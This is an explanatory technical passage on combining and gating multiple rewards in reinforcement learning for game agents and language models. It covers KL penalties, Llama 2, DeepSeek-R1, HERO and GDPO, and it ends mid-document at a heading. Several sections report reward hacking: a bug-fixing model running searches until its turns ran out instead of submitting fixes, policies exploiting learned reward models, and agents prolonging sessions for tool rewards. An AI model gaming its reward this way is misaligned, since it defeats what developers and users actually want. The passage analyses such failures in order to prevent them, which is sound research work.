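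Two studies of language models reached different conclusions about how strict a gate should be. Under the hard gate in *H²R* (2026), a model solving mathematics problems received a reward of 0.6 for a correct answer and up to 0.4 more for its working, but nothing if the answer was wrong. Accuracy was 45.65% with the hard gate, 41.30% with a soft gate and 39.13% with none. These percentages match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the hard gate's lead may come from only two or three problems. Without a gate, 34.2% of wrong answers had high scores for working, compared with 18.7% under the soft gate.

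*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found the opposite when a learned reward model supplied the main score. Hard gates at several thresholds performed worse than multiplying the main reward by the secondary one, and made the responses too short. The two methods are identical when the main score only marks answers as right or wrong. A mathematics answer is either right or wrong, but a learned score of 0.49 may mean the same as 0.51, so there is more reason to use a soft gate with a preference model.

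The developer can also start with an easy threshold and tighten it. For example, they could set c at the median score of the agent's current play, so that half of its episodes pass, and raise it whenever the pass rate reaches 80%. Skalse and colleagues similarly shrink the tolerance during training. Motif also used a median as its cut-off for messages. But a gate that always followed the agent's own median would fail half of its episodes even after people were satisfied, so c has to stop rising at some fixed standard.

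### Errors in the preference score

An episode gate can turn a small error in the preference score into a large error in the reward. Suppose natural play scores 280 points with a standard deviation of 14, and the preference model wrongly rejects 10% of natural episodes. The agent receives nothing in those episodes, and the standard deviation of its reward rises to about 85. The average reward is still 252, so natural play beats frantic play even if the model wrongly accepts 10% of frantic episodes. But the agent needs many more episodes to learn that natural play earns more.

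Gating each step separately reduces the noise. If the model wrongly withholds the points on 10% of steps, and these errors are independent, the average is again 252 but the standard deviation stays at about 14. Real models tend to repeat mistakes in similar situations, so the benefit would usually be smaller. An agent can also exploit a step gate by playing frantically between hits and naturally whenever a hit lands. An episode gate prevents this, but the agent doesn't learn until the end of the episode whether any of its points counted.

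Errors that favour one exploit are worse than random ones. If the preference model accepts trapping more than 63% of the time, trapping earns more than the 252 earned by natural play, and the agent will choose it. The gate can still help if the model distinguishes trapping from natural play reasonably well. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained an auditor to detect language-model responses that exploited a reward model, and used its verdicts to reduce their reward. Among responses with very high scores, genuine responses and exploits differed by only 0.02 in original reward. After gating, genuine responses kept 78% to 82% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%. A stronger gate removed more exploits, but beyond a certain strength it also suppressed good responses.

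The threshold itself is hard to choose because a preference score has an arbitrary offset and scale, so 0.5 means nothing without a reference. The developer can supply one by picking an episode that people find just acceptable, with score H₀, and setting the threshold as a probability of beating it:

1 / [1 + exp(H₀ − H)] ≥ p

With p = 40%, an episode passes if its score is no more than about 0.41 below the reference. Comparing scores with a reference removes the offset, but the probabilities may still be too confident. People should therefore label a few hundred new episodes as acceptable or unacceptable, so that the developer can count how many unacceptable episodes the gate passes and how many acceptable ones it rejects. They have to repeat this check whenever the reward model is retrained.

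### Settling at the threshold

An agent gains nothing by doing better than the gate requires. Once every episode passes, the gate no longer distinguishes between episodes, and only points affect the updates. The agent will then drift towards play that scores more points until some episodes begin to fail. *CONCUR* (2026) similarly describes a gated secondary reward in language models that "acts alone" once the main reward reaches its maximum.

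*CONCUR* adjusts the secondary scores so that they never contradict the order set by the main reward. If the main reward is pass or fail, the adjustment removes all differences between the secondary scores of responses that pass. This suits a secondary reward that is only a hint. But a game developer who wants the agent to score as well as possible within an acceptable style would lose the score differences needed to train for that.

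Constrained agents also tend to break a constraint about as often as its limit allows. Girgis and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid containing lava without letting its battery run low, and set a 1% limit on the rate of each kind of breach. When they standardised the rewards separately, the multipliers adjusted until both rates rose towards 1%. Adding the rewards before standardising them kept both rates near zero, but only because of how the rewards happened to be scaled, since the multipliers were small.

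A developer should therefore set the threshold at the quality people want, plus a margin for the preference model's errors. If episodes become acceptable at 0.5 and the model's scores have a typical error of 0.1, a threshold of 0.7 leaves a margin of twice that error. The developer can also keep a small preference reward inside the gate, so that the agent still gains from improving its style.

### Which reward should gate which?

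Most recent studies of agents that act over many steps use a sparse measure of success to gate frequent rewards for good habits. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to fix software bugs in up to 15 turns. The model received 10 for a correct fix, 0 for one that failed the tests, −1 for submitting no changes and −2 for never submitting. It could also earn up to 0.4 per turn for using its tools properly. If these rewards were simply added, a model that used tools for all 15 turns and never submitted could earn 6 − 2 = 4, while one that submitted a failed fix after five turns could earn at most 2.

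The model trained on the sum of the rewards learned to run search commands until its turns ran out. The share of tasks in which it submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4%. When Sun and colleagues gave the tool rewards only if the model had submitted an actual change, this share rose to 93.8% after 75 updates. They also used a gate at each turn that withheld the other tool rewards if the model's command was badly formatted.

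The gate prevented the collapse, but the model didn't learn to fix bugs, solving 0.2% of the tasks both before and after training. At its peak, it submitted something in 93.8% of tasks but changed the code in only 22.4%. Much of the improvement therefore came from avoiding the −2 penalty for never submitting. Opening the gate only for a correct fix slowed learning because the model almost never produced one, and leaving it always open led to collapse. *OpenReward* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a model that searches for evidence before judging an answer. The model searched too much when every search earned a reward and too little when only the final judgement did.

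*Gated-BEPO* (2026) uses a gate for a different purpose, to decide when an agent should trust the credit assigned to a single step. The gate opens only in situations that the agent has seen lead to at least two different next situations, because otherwise there is nothing to compare. Using the gate worked better than trusting the credit at every step.

In games, some researchers reverse the direction and make points the condition for style. Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Like RL*, wanted agents in 3D games to stop shaking and spinning. They did not know how much shaking an agent needed to collect bananas in one of the games, so a limit on shaking would have been a guess. They instead minimised the unnatural behaviour subject to a minimum score, which they suggest setting at 80% of the best score without the restriction. The multiplier then belongs to the score and rises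 while the agent scores too little:

λ ← max(0, λ + μ(V_min − V))

Here V is the agent's score, V_min the minimum and μ the speed of adjustment. In practice, they replaced the multiplier with a soft gate that weights the penalty for unnatural behaviour by

W / [1 + exp((V_min − V) / b)]

where W is the maximum weight and b controls how gradually the gate opens. The penalty is at half strength when the agent reaches the minimum score and close to zero when it is far below. Ho and colleagues report that their agents shook and spun much less while scoring about as well as before. The agents also outscored human players, shaking less than they did but spinning slightly more.

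Microsoft Research applied the same idea to a style reward learned from comparisons. The designer sets the lowest acceptable task reward, and the style weight shrinks from its maximum to zero as the task reward falls from its starting level to that floor. In tests with floors between 110 and 150, the task reward fell to each floor as the agent moved further from the walls. The agent started at 150, so a floor of 150 left no room for the task reward to fall, and the agent's style hardly changed.

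With a floor on points, the engine measures performance exactly and in units the designer understands, such as seconds to reach a goal, but the floor guarantees only the points. In the running example, a floor at 80% of frantic play's 300 points is 240, which natural play passes easily. Once the agent discovers trapping, the floor rises to 80% of the new best score, or 320, which neither natural nor brisk play reaches. The agent would then have to trap its opponents often enough for people to dislike at least a quarter of its episodes. A fixed floor of 240 would avoid this. Above the floor, the agent also maximises the preference score without limit, so it has more reason to look for the reward model's errors than it would with a gate it only has to pass.

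The preference should gate the points if the developer would refuse to release an agent that people dislike, however well it plays. If competence matters most and style is an improvement on it, the points should gate the preference. A developer who needs both can use two constraints, as Roy and colleagues did when they made success a constraint alongside the others. If the agent still breaks both limits after long training and both multipliers keep rising, the limits may be incompatible, and the developer has to decide which one to relax.

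## Where does the same mismatch appear in language-model training?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When developers train it by reinforcement learning, each token is an action and the whole response is an episode. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to teach a chat model what people prefer, the model gets one preference score at the end of its response and a small penalty at every token. As with game agents, the preference signal is sparse and the competing signal is dense, but developers add the penalty deliberately to limit how far training can change the model.

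### One score at the end, a penalty at every token

Training starts from a model that can already answer questions, and developers keep an unchanged copy of it. A reward model, fitted to comparisons between responses, gives each finished response a score h. Let π(yₜ) be the probability that the trained model gives to token yₜ, after the prompt and the earlier tokens, and let π₀(yₜ) be the starting model's probability. The reward for the token is

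rₜ = −β log[π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ)], plus h if yₜ is the last token

Added up over a response and averaged over many responses, this gives the objective in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models:

E[h] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting one. A token can receive a small bonus if the trained model gives it a lower probability than the starting model did, but the average penalty is never negative. Dividing the objective by β gives the preference a weight of 1/β, which corresponds to λ, so a β of 0.01 is equivalent to a λ of 100.

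Even with that large weight, the penalty can exceed the preference score. Suppose β is 0.01 and the log ratio averages 0.1 per token, so the trained model makes its chosen tokens about 10% more probable than the starting model does. Each token then adds 0.001 to the penalty. If the response scores 1 above the starting model's average, the penalty exceeds that gain once the response is longer than 1,000 tokens.

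| Tokens in the response | Total penalty | Net gain | Largest average log ratio that a gain of 1 can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 2 | −1 | 0.05 |
| 20,000 | 20 | −19 | 0.005 |

At 2,000 tokens, the penalty is twice the gain, so the model would score higher by returning to its starting behaviour, which has no penalty. Under the best policy, the total penalty therefore never exceeds the gain in preference score. A gain of 1 can offset the penalty for a total divergence of at most 100, whatever the response length, so longer responses allow less divergence per token.

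Training doesn't have to change every token equally. If 20 tokens decide whether people like a 2,000-token response, and training changes the probabilities of only those tokens, with a log ratio of 2 each, the penalty is 0.4 and the net gain is 0.6. But the learning algorithm has to find those 20 tokens from a single score at the end of the response.

A common setting of PPO makes that harder, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1*, their paper on a reasoning model. PPO's advantage estimate blends actual rewards with the value function's predictions, and the setting controls the blend. At the usual value of 0.95, a reward's direct effect shrinks by 5% for each token between it and the action, so 100 tokens before the end a final score counts for 0.6% of its size, while the penalty on a token counts in full at that token. On mathematics problems, where the reward for a correct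 answer also arrives at the end, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at 0.95 and nearly as well at 1.0, which removes the shrinkage.

Guo and colleagues also point out that PPO's summed penalty may discourage long responses. That would hold back a reasoning model like theirs, which learned to solve harder problems by writing more. GRPO avoids this by adding the penalty directly to the training loss instead of to the rewards.

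### How developers set the penalty

A score tick in a game rewards survival whether or not the developer meant it to, whereas the KL penalty protects against errors in the reward model. Meta's researchers found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking. If it dominates, though, the trained model ends up much like the original. Lowering β gives the preference reward more influence, but carries the same risk as raising λ.

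*Llama 2* kept β fixed during training, at 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models. The researchers first standardised the preference scores, partly to balance them properly against the penalty. They also checked the trained models with a second reward model, fitted to a broader collection of public data, and saw no sign that the two reward models had diverged.

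Guo and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, but replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limits how far the model can move in each 400 steps, but sets no fixed limit over the whole run. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used a coefficient of 0.001 for one model and no penalty for another.

A developer can also choose a target divergence and use the multiplier rule described earlier for constraints to adjust β automatically. This keeps the divergence steady if the scale of the preference scores drifts, but the developer still has to judge how much divergence is safe.

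### Llama 2's switch between two preferences

Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and adding their scores would have let a very helpful response make up for being unsafe. *Llama 2* instead used one score at a time:

R = safety score, if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15
R = helpfulness score, otherwise

On Meta's safety test set, the threshold of 0.15 flagged 55% of unsafe responses, and 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. Tagging the prompts therefore mattered, because the threshold alone would have left nearly half of the unsafe responses to be scored on helpfulness.

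The rule resembles a gate, except that a response that fails still earns its safety score. Near the threshold, making a response safer can therefore reduce its reward. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 receives 0.14, while a slightly safer version that scores 0.16 for safety but only 0.05 for helpfulness receives 0.05.

### Rewards that a program can check

Many language models now also learn from rule-based rewards. A program called a verifier compares the model's final answer with a known answer or runs its code on tests. Developers often add rewards for the right format or length, and *GDPO* describes simply summing the rewards as common practice.

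Each of these rewards usually arrives once per response, so none dominates by being more frequent, but an easy reward can still dominate a hard one. Under GRPO, a reward that is equal for every response to a prompt has no effect. Suppose the model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and gets the format right half the time and the answer right 1% of the time. For 85% of prompts, all 16 answers are wrong, and format alone determines the update. Doubling the weight on correct answers would change nothing for those prompts, because all 16 responses would still get the same reward for correctness. This is consistent with the observation in *GDPO* that a model often optimizes a much easier reward over a harder one, whatever the weights.

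Once the model formats every response correctly, the format reward also becomes constant and stops affecting training. A length reward may keep competing with correctness because responses still differ in length.

A learned preference score can outweigh a verifier's reward because it varies in almost every group of responses and its scale is arbitrary. If half the answers are correct, a reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5. An uncorrelated preference score with a standard deviation of 3 would then supply 97% of the variance of the sum. This reverses the usual problem in games, where the exact reward drowns out the learned one.

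### Why DeepSeek-R1 used preferences only at the end

Guo and colleagues trained a first model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps on two equally weighted, rule-checked rewards, one for accuracy and one for format. They avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because they had seen such models exploited during large-scale training. R1-Zero reasoned well but sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response.

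When training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. The researchers accepted the loss because people prefer readable output.

DeepSeek-R1 went through two stages of reinforcement learning, with further imitation training in between. The reward in the second stage was

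R = R_reasoning + R_general + R_language

where R_reasoning is the rule-checked reward and R_general is a learned preference score plus a format reward. The formula looks like a mixed objective, but the rule-checked reward applied to reasoning prompts and the preference score to general ones. Each general prompt also belonged to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, with its own reward model. Correctness and preference therefore seldom competed over the same response. They competed through the network's shared parameters, and the number of prompts of each kind mattered as well as the size of the rewards.

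The second stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the general prompts and preference rewards appeared only in the last 400. Guo and colleagues explain that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. They show a run in which the helpfulness score rose while the model's results on Codeforces programming problems got worse. This run does not show that 400 steps was the best length. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover DeepSeek-R1, instead says that preference rewards came late because they became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

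The two explanations lead to different advice. If the problem is fragile reasoning, a strong model could train on preferences for as long as the developer likes, but if it is reward hacking, even a strong model needs a short preference stage or a better reward model.

Over the whole second stage, the model's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, two benchmarks in which another language model judges the responses. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. The model evidently learned from the preference reward without losing its reasoning ability, though the results don't separate the effects of the last 400 steps from those of the first 1,300. The ArenaHard gain also needs some caution because the helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 comparisons that an earlier DeepSeek model made using ArenaHard's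 prompt format, so the reward and the benchmark applied similar standards.

### Scaling preferences within the verifier's groups

Tao and colleagues scored each response with a combination of a verifier and a reward model, which have different weaknesses. They tested several of each on 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to check. The best rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers but recognised only 68% of the correct ones, and the strictest recognised 10%. A reward model with a low threshold recognised 92% of correct answers but also accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

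Their method, HERO, lets the verifier divide the responses to a prompt into accepted and rejected ones, then rescales the reward model's scores within each group:

rejected: r = −a + 2au
accepted: r = 1 − a + 2au

Here u runs from 0 for the lowest score in the group to 1 for the highest, and a sets the width of the range. With a = 0.05, rejected responses receive between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so no preference score can lift a rejected response above an accepted one. If the verifier rejects every response, the reward model still ranks them, so the language model can still learn from the group.

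The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. Every figure in the second column appears to be a score on the 250-problem HardVerify-Math benchmark, since HERO's figure matches its score there.

| Reward | Average on four easy-to-check test sets | Hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Verifier alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
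| Weighted sum, verifier weight 0.1 | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Weighted sum, verifier weight 0.5 | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Weighted sum, verifier weight 0.9 | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The best weighted sum was no better than the verifier alone, since they differed by only one problem on the hard set. HERO beat the verifier on that set by about three standard errors. The comparison doesn't include the scale of the reward model's scores. If they were raw scores, then even with a verifier weight of 0.9, a response could gain more from 10 extra preference points (0.1 × 10 = 1) than from being correct (0.9).

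Raw scores can move that far. When Tao and colleagues trained with only the reward model on problems the verifier had trouble checking, the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150. HERO's scaling removes any increase shared by all the responses in a group.

The narrow range limits the reward model less than it seems to, because GRPO normally divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. Suppose a prompt has eight responses with evenly spaced scores. If the verifier rejects them all, the best and worst differ by 0.1 in reward but by about 3 in advantage. If it accepts four, the average accepted and rejected responses differ by only about 2 in advantage. The reward model therefore has its full effect on prompts where the verifier scores every response the same.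 This can help when the verifier has rejected correct answers, and grading the rejected responses improved accuracy more than grading the accepted ones. But the policy can also hack the reward model on problems it never solves.

HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a factor that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would cancel this factor, so it can only affect training in a version without that division. Adding the factor raised accuracy on the hard problems from 69.4% to 73.2%, a difference of about one standard error.

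HERO helped less when the training problems were hard to check. A model trained with HERO on 2,000 such problems scored 59.0% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 59.2% for one trained with the reward model alone. A verifier that rejects most correct answers leaves HERO with little except the reward model's ranking.

### From single responses to agents

In the earlier 1,000-step game, points outweighed the preference because they arrived far more often. In a single response, the KL penalty is usually the only reward signal that arrives much more often than the others. Other imbalances come from difficulty, spread and noise, so counting how often each reward arrives won't reveal them. A developer can instead measure the share of prompts on which each reward varies and how widely it varies on those prompts.

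A verifier's signal is also less exact than a game engine's. The best verifier in Tao and colleagues' test missed about a third of the correct answers, whereas an engine that counts damage doesn't miss hits at anything like that rate. Giving the verifier's signal more weight also gives its mistakes more weight.

The frequency problem also occurs when a language model acts as an agent, calling tools and reading the results over many turns. Suppose it earns 0.1 for each valid tool call, makes one on 80% of its turns, and receives +1 or −1 from the user at the end. A 50-turn session earns 4 from tool calls on average, and a 10-turn session earns 0.8. This difference of 3.2 is larger than the 2 points between a satisfied and a dissatisfied user, so the agent gains by prolonging the session, much as Sun and colleagues' bug-fixing model did.

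A per-token KL penalty has the opposite effect. If each turn takes 400 tokens and the penalty is 0.001 per token, the 40 extra turns add a penalty of 16, and the agent gains by stopping early. The user's opinion has little influence in either case. Keeping the penalty outside the rewards, as GRPO does, removes the pressure to stop but leaves the reward for continuing.

Even without competing rewards, one score for a long session reveals little about which turn earned it. Standard GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a useful first turn and a harmful thirtieth turn would receive equal credit. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, on reasoning models, still lists assigning credit over long tasks as a major research problem.

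*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) splits the credit for a simpler task, answering questions about images. The model first describes the image and then reasons towards an answer. In a second pass, it answers from its description alone, and the description earns a reward if that answer is correct. Each pass has its own advantage and KL penalty, because the researchers expected a single sum to hide which part had earned the reward. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 20 training steps took about 13 hours instead of 10.5. The method requires testing the description separately, and few turns in a 50-turn session can be tested this way.

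## Does normalising each reward separately fix it for language models?

Normalising each reward separately stops a reward with a wide spread from hiding one with a narrow spread, and language models trained this way usually score slightly better. However, a model can still learn an easy reward first and do worse on a hard one as a result. In the clearest experiment on that problem, giving the easy reward only for correct answers helped more than changing its weight.

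### What GRPO loses by adding the rewards first

GRPO gives a response with total reward R the advantage

A = [R − mean(R)] / SD(R)

where the mean and standard deviation come from the group of responses to the same prompt. When there are several rewards, R is usually their sum.

*GDPO*, a paper by NVIDIA researchers, shows that this calculation can produce the same advantages from different rewards. Suppose a model writes two responses to a prompt, and each can earn 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for the right format. If one response earns nothing and the other earns 1 point, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better response earns both points instead, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, but the advantages are unchanged. The update is therefore equally strong whether the better response met one requirement or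 both.

Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), standardises each reward within the group, adds the results and then standardises the sums over the whole batch of prompts:

Aₖ = [rₖ − mean(rₖ)] / SD(rₖ)

S = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

Â = [S − batch mean of S] / (batch SD of S)

Here rₖ is reward k and wₖ is its weight. The table applies both methods to the example, using equal weights and a batch that has one prompt of each kind.

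| Total rewards of the two responses | GRPO | GDPO before batch rescaling | GDPO after batch rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.55, +0.55 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 | −1.10, +1.10 |

The rescaling over the batch keeps the updates from growing as developers add more rewards. Without it, some of NVIDIA's training runs failed to converge.

Separate standardisation also gives more credit for a rare success. Suppose 1 of 16 responses is correct and 8 have the right format. GRPO counts each success as one point, but under GDPO, being correct raises a response's advantage by 4, while having the right format raises it by about 1.9. The harder reward therefore gains influence whenever at least one response in the group earns it.

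When two rewards conflict directly, both GRPO and GDPO can give every response an advantage of zero. Suppose two of three responses earn only the point for correctness and the third earns only the point for format. All three total 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. GDPO computes advantages of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for correctness and the opposite values for format, so with equal weights they cancel.

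Ichihara and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy, MO-GRPO, in September 2025. It reweights each reward according to its variance, so that all contribute evenly to the update and the developer doesn't have to tune their scales by hand. It outperformed GRPO in the 50-option test described earlier, in translation from English into Japanese and Chinese, and in following instructions. As with game rewards, a developer who gives every reward equal influence is still choosing priorities.

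### Five runs of tool calling

NVIDIA's researchers first compared the methods on tool calling, where a model must pick the right software function and fill in its arguments. They gave each response a correctness reward between −3 and 3, based on how well its calls matched the expected ones, and a format reward of 0 or 1, based on its layout. They trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on about 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per question. The table shows averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard benchmark.

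| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO improved both measures, though reinforcement learning of either kind produced most of the improvement over the untrained models. Some developers leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Doing so would distinguish the two cases in the earlier example (±0.5 and ±1), but here the model trained without the division never learned the format (0%), although it earned about as much correctness reward as the GDPO model.

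NVIDIA's researchers suggest that removing the division makes training unstable. The sizes of the two rewards may also explain the result. When all four responses to a prompt are equally correct, only the format reward varies, and GRPO's division scales that difference up to the usual size. Without the division, format rewards differ by at most 1, while correctness rewards on other prompts can differ by as much as 6. The correctness reward would then swamp the format reward across the batch.

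### An easy length reward and a hard correctness reward

The second experiment tested two rewards that conflict. NVIDIA's researchers trained three models on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems for 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem. Each response received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a separate reward of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. These models often use many more tokens to reason, so the limit could lead to fewer correct answers, but writing less is far easier to learn than solving harder problems.

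Under both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under both methods, but more under GDPO. Under GRPO, correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps, while the longest responses in each batch became much longer.

This early phase resembles swamping, but it ended once almost every response was short enough. The length reward then hardly varied within a group, so correctness again determined most of the updates.

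The damage was still visible at the end of training. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition, with the share of responses over 4,000 tokens in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

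GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but none of the trained models matched its untrained version's accuracy. On easier problem sets, the limit reduced accuracy only slightly, and several models improved.

The researchers then tried to prioritise correctness by reducing the weight on the length reward for the 7-billion-parameter model. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently raise that share. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

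A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 10% of the time when it stays within the length limit and 30% of the time when it exceeds it. The table shows the average reward for each choice under the plain weighted sum and under a rule that gives the length reward only for correct answers.

| Reward | Stay within the limit | Exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness + length | 1.10 | 0.30 |
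| Correctness + 0.5 × length | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Correctness + 0.25 × length | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Correctness + length, if correct | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With the weighted sum, a longer response increases the total reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the weight on length. At a weight of 0.5, that means a gain of more than 50 percentage points, which few problems allow. GDPO's standardisation changes the thresholds, but a short wrong answer still earns some reward for being short. The early loss of correctness therefore seems to come more from a wrong objective than from a lost signal, so better normalisation is unlikely to remove it.

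When the length reward depends on correctness, a longer response is worthwhile if it more than doubles the chance of a correct answer. That is much more likely on hard problems, where the chance starts low. NVIDIA's researchers tested this conditional reward on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method and length reward | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, always paid | 50.2% | 2.1% |
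| GRPO, paid only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, always paid | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, paid only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, correctness dipped only slightly at the start of training and ended above the untrained model's 55.4%. However, more answers were overlong, mostly on hard problems. On the easier MATH benchmark, the share of overlong answers rose to only 1.4%. Lowering the weight on length also began to work as intended, with overlong answers increasing steadily as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25.

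The accuracy gain is less certain than the change in length. AIME has 30 problems, so a gain of 4.6 percentage points means about 1.4 more problems solved. On the other four benchmarks, the change in accuracy under GDPO ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.9.

For programming, the same researchers combined the conditional length reward with a main reward for the share of tests passed. Training with GDPO raised that share by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points over GRPO on four benchmarks. When they added a reward for code that runs without errors, this difference almost disappeared, but GDPO's responses had fewer errors and exceeded the length limit less often. Which goals GDPO improves most therefore seems to depend on which other rewards are present.

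### A reward with ten times the gradient

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each of two rewards acted on a 1.5-billion-parameter model as it trained on mathematics problems without seeing any correct answers. The agreement reward was larger when more of the model's seven responses to a problem reached the same answer. The confidence reward was larger when the model's next-token predictions were further from treating every token as equally likely.

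Adding the raw rewards and standardising the total left the gradient from the confidence reward 10 to 20 times as large as the gradient from agreement throughout training. Standardising the rewards separately made the two gradients similar in size. It also improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Accuracy peaked at 73.0%, compared with 69.4% when the rewards were added first. After 280 steps, the figures were 67.2% and 46.5%. Each figure comes from a single run.

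Joarder and colleagues did not compare the full gradients gₑ and λgₕ, because they measured the gradient with respect to each token's log-probability rather than the network's parameters. For each token, a reward's gradient is proportional to its advantage, so the ratio is mostly another measure of the difference in the rewards' spreads. In the parameter gradients, contributions from different tokens can reinforce or cancel one another, so the real imbalance could be larger or smaller. The difference in accuracy is better evidence that the imbalance mattered.

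Giving the rewards equal influence did not make them safe to optimise. Without a further safeguard, the model with separately standardised rewards fell from 56.6% accuracy at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260, and its responses shrank to short templates. Neither reward checked whether an answer was right. Joarder and colleagues prevented the collapse by penalising the 2% of tokens that contributed most to the loss of variety in the model's output, and accuracy was still 64.9% at step 340.

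### Do other researchers find the same gains?

In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO and GDPO while testing their own method. They trained models to write database queries in SQL, follow instructions with 5 to 13 separate constraints, and call tools, much as in NVIDIA's experiment. The table shows average scores and standard deviations over repeated runs. The tool-calling benchmark has two parts, Non-Live and Live.

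| Task and model size | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries, 3B | 65.4 ± 1.2 | 67.3 ± 1.7 |
| Database queries, 7B | 70.9 ± 0.3 | 71.6 ± 0.3 |
| Instructions, 4B | 61.1 ± 0.3 | 61.4 ± 0.8 |
| Instructions, 7B | 56.5 ± 0.6 | 56.7 ± 0.8 |
| Tool calling, 1.5B, Non-Live | 78.0 ± 0.8 | 79.3 ± 1.7 |
| Tool calling, 1.5B, Live | 64.8 ± 0.6 | 67.1 ± 2.4 |
| Tool calling, 3B, Non-Live | 81.8 ± 0.8 | 82.4 ± 0.5 |
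| Tool calling, 3B, Live | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 68.9 ± 0.4 |

GDPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but in five of them the difference was smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations. The results support a small average benefit. GDPO also learned faster on tool calling with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, reaching a format reward of 0.8 in a median of 19 steps, compared with 34 for GRPO.

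The tool-calling runs also show that how easy a reward is to earn depends on how the developer designs it. Correctness rose early under every method and the format took longer, even though a fixed layout sounds easier to produce than a correct call. The correctness reward gives partial credit for each matching name or value, whereas the format reward is all or nothing.

A test with a stricter length reward was less favourable to GDPO. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a length reward that fell from 1 at 1,024 tokens to 0 at 2,048. After training with GDPO, the average response shrank from 2,212 tokens to 487, and average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 47.8% to 42.6%. This confirms that a model trained with GDPO can still lose accuracy when a length reward is easy to earn. The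 GRPO model did much worse, at 33.2%, but its training also included a format reward and a KL penalty, so the comparison can't show how much separate standardisation helped.

### Weights that follow the state of training

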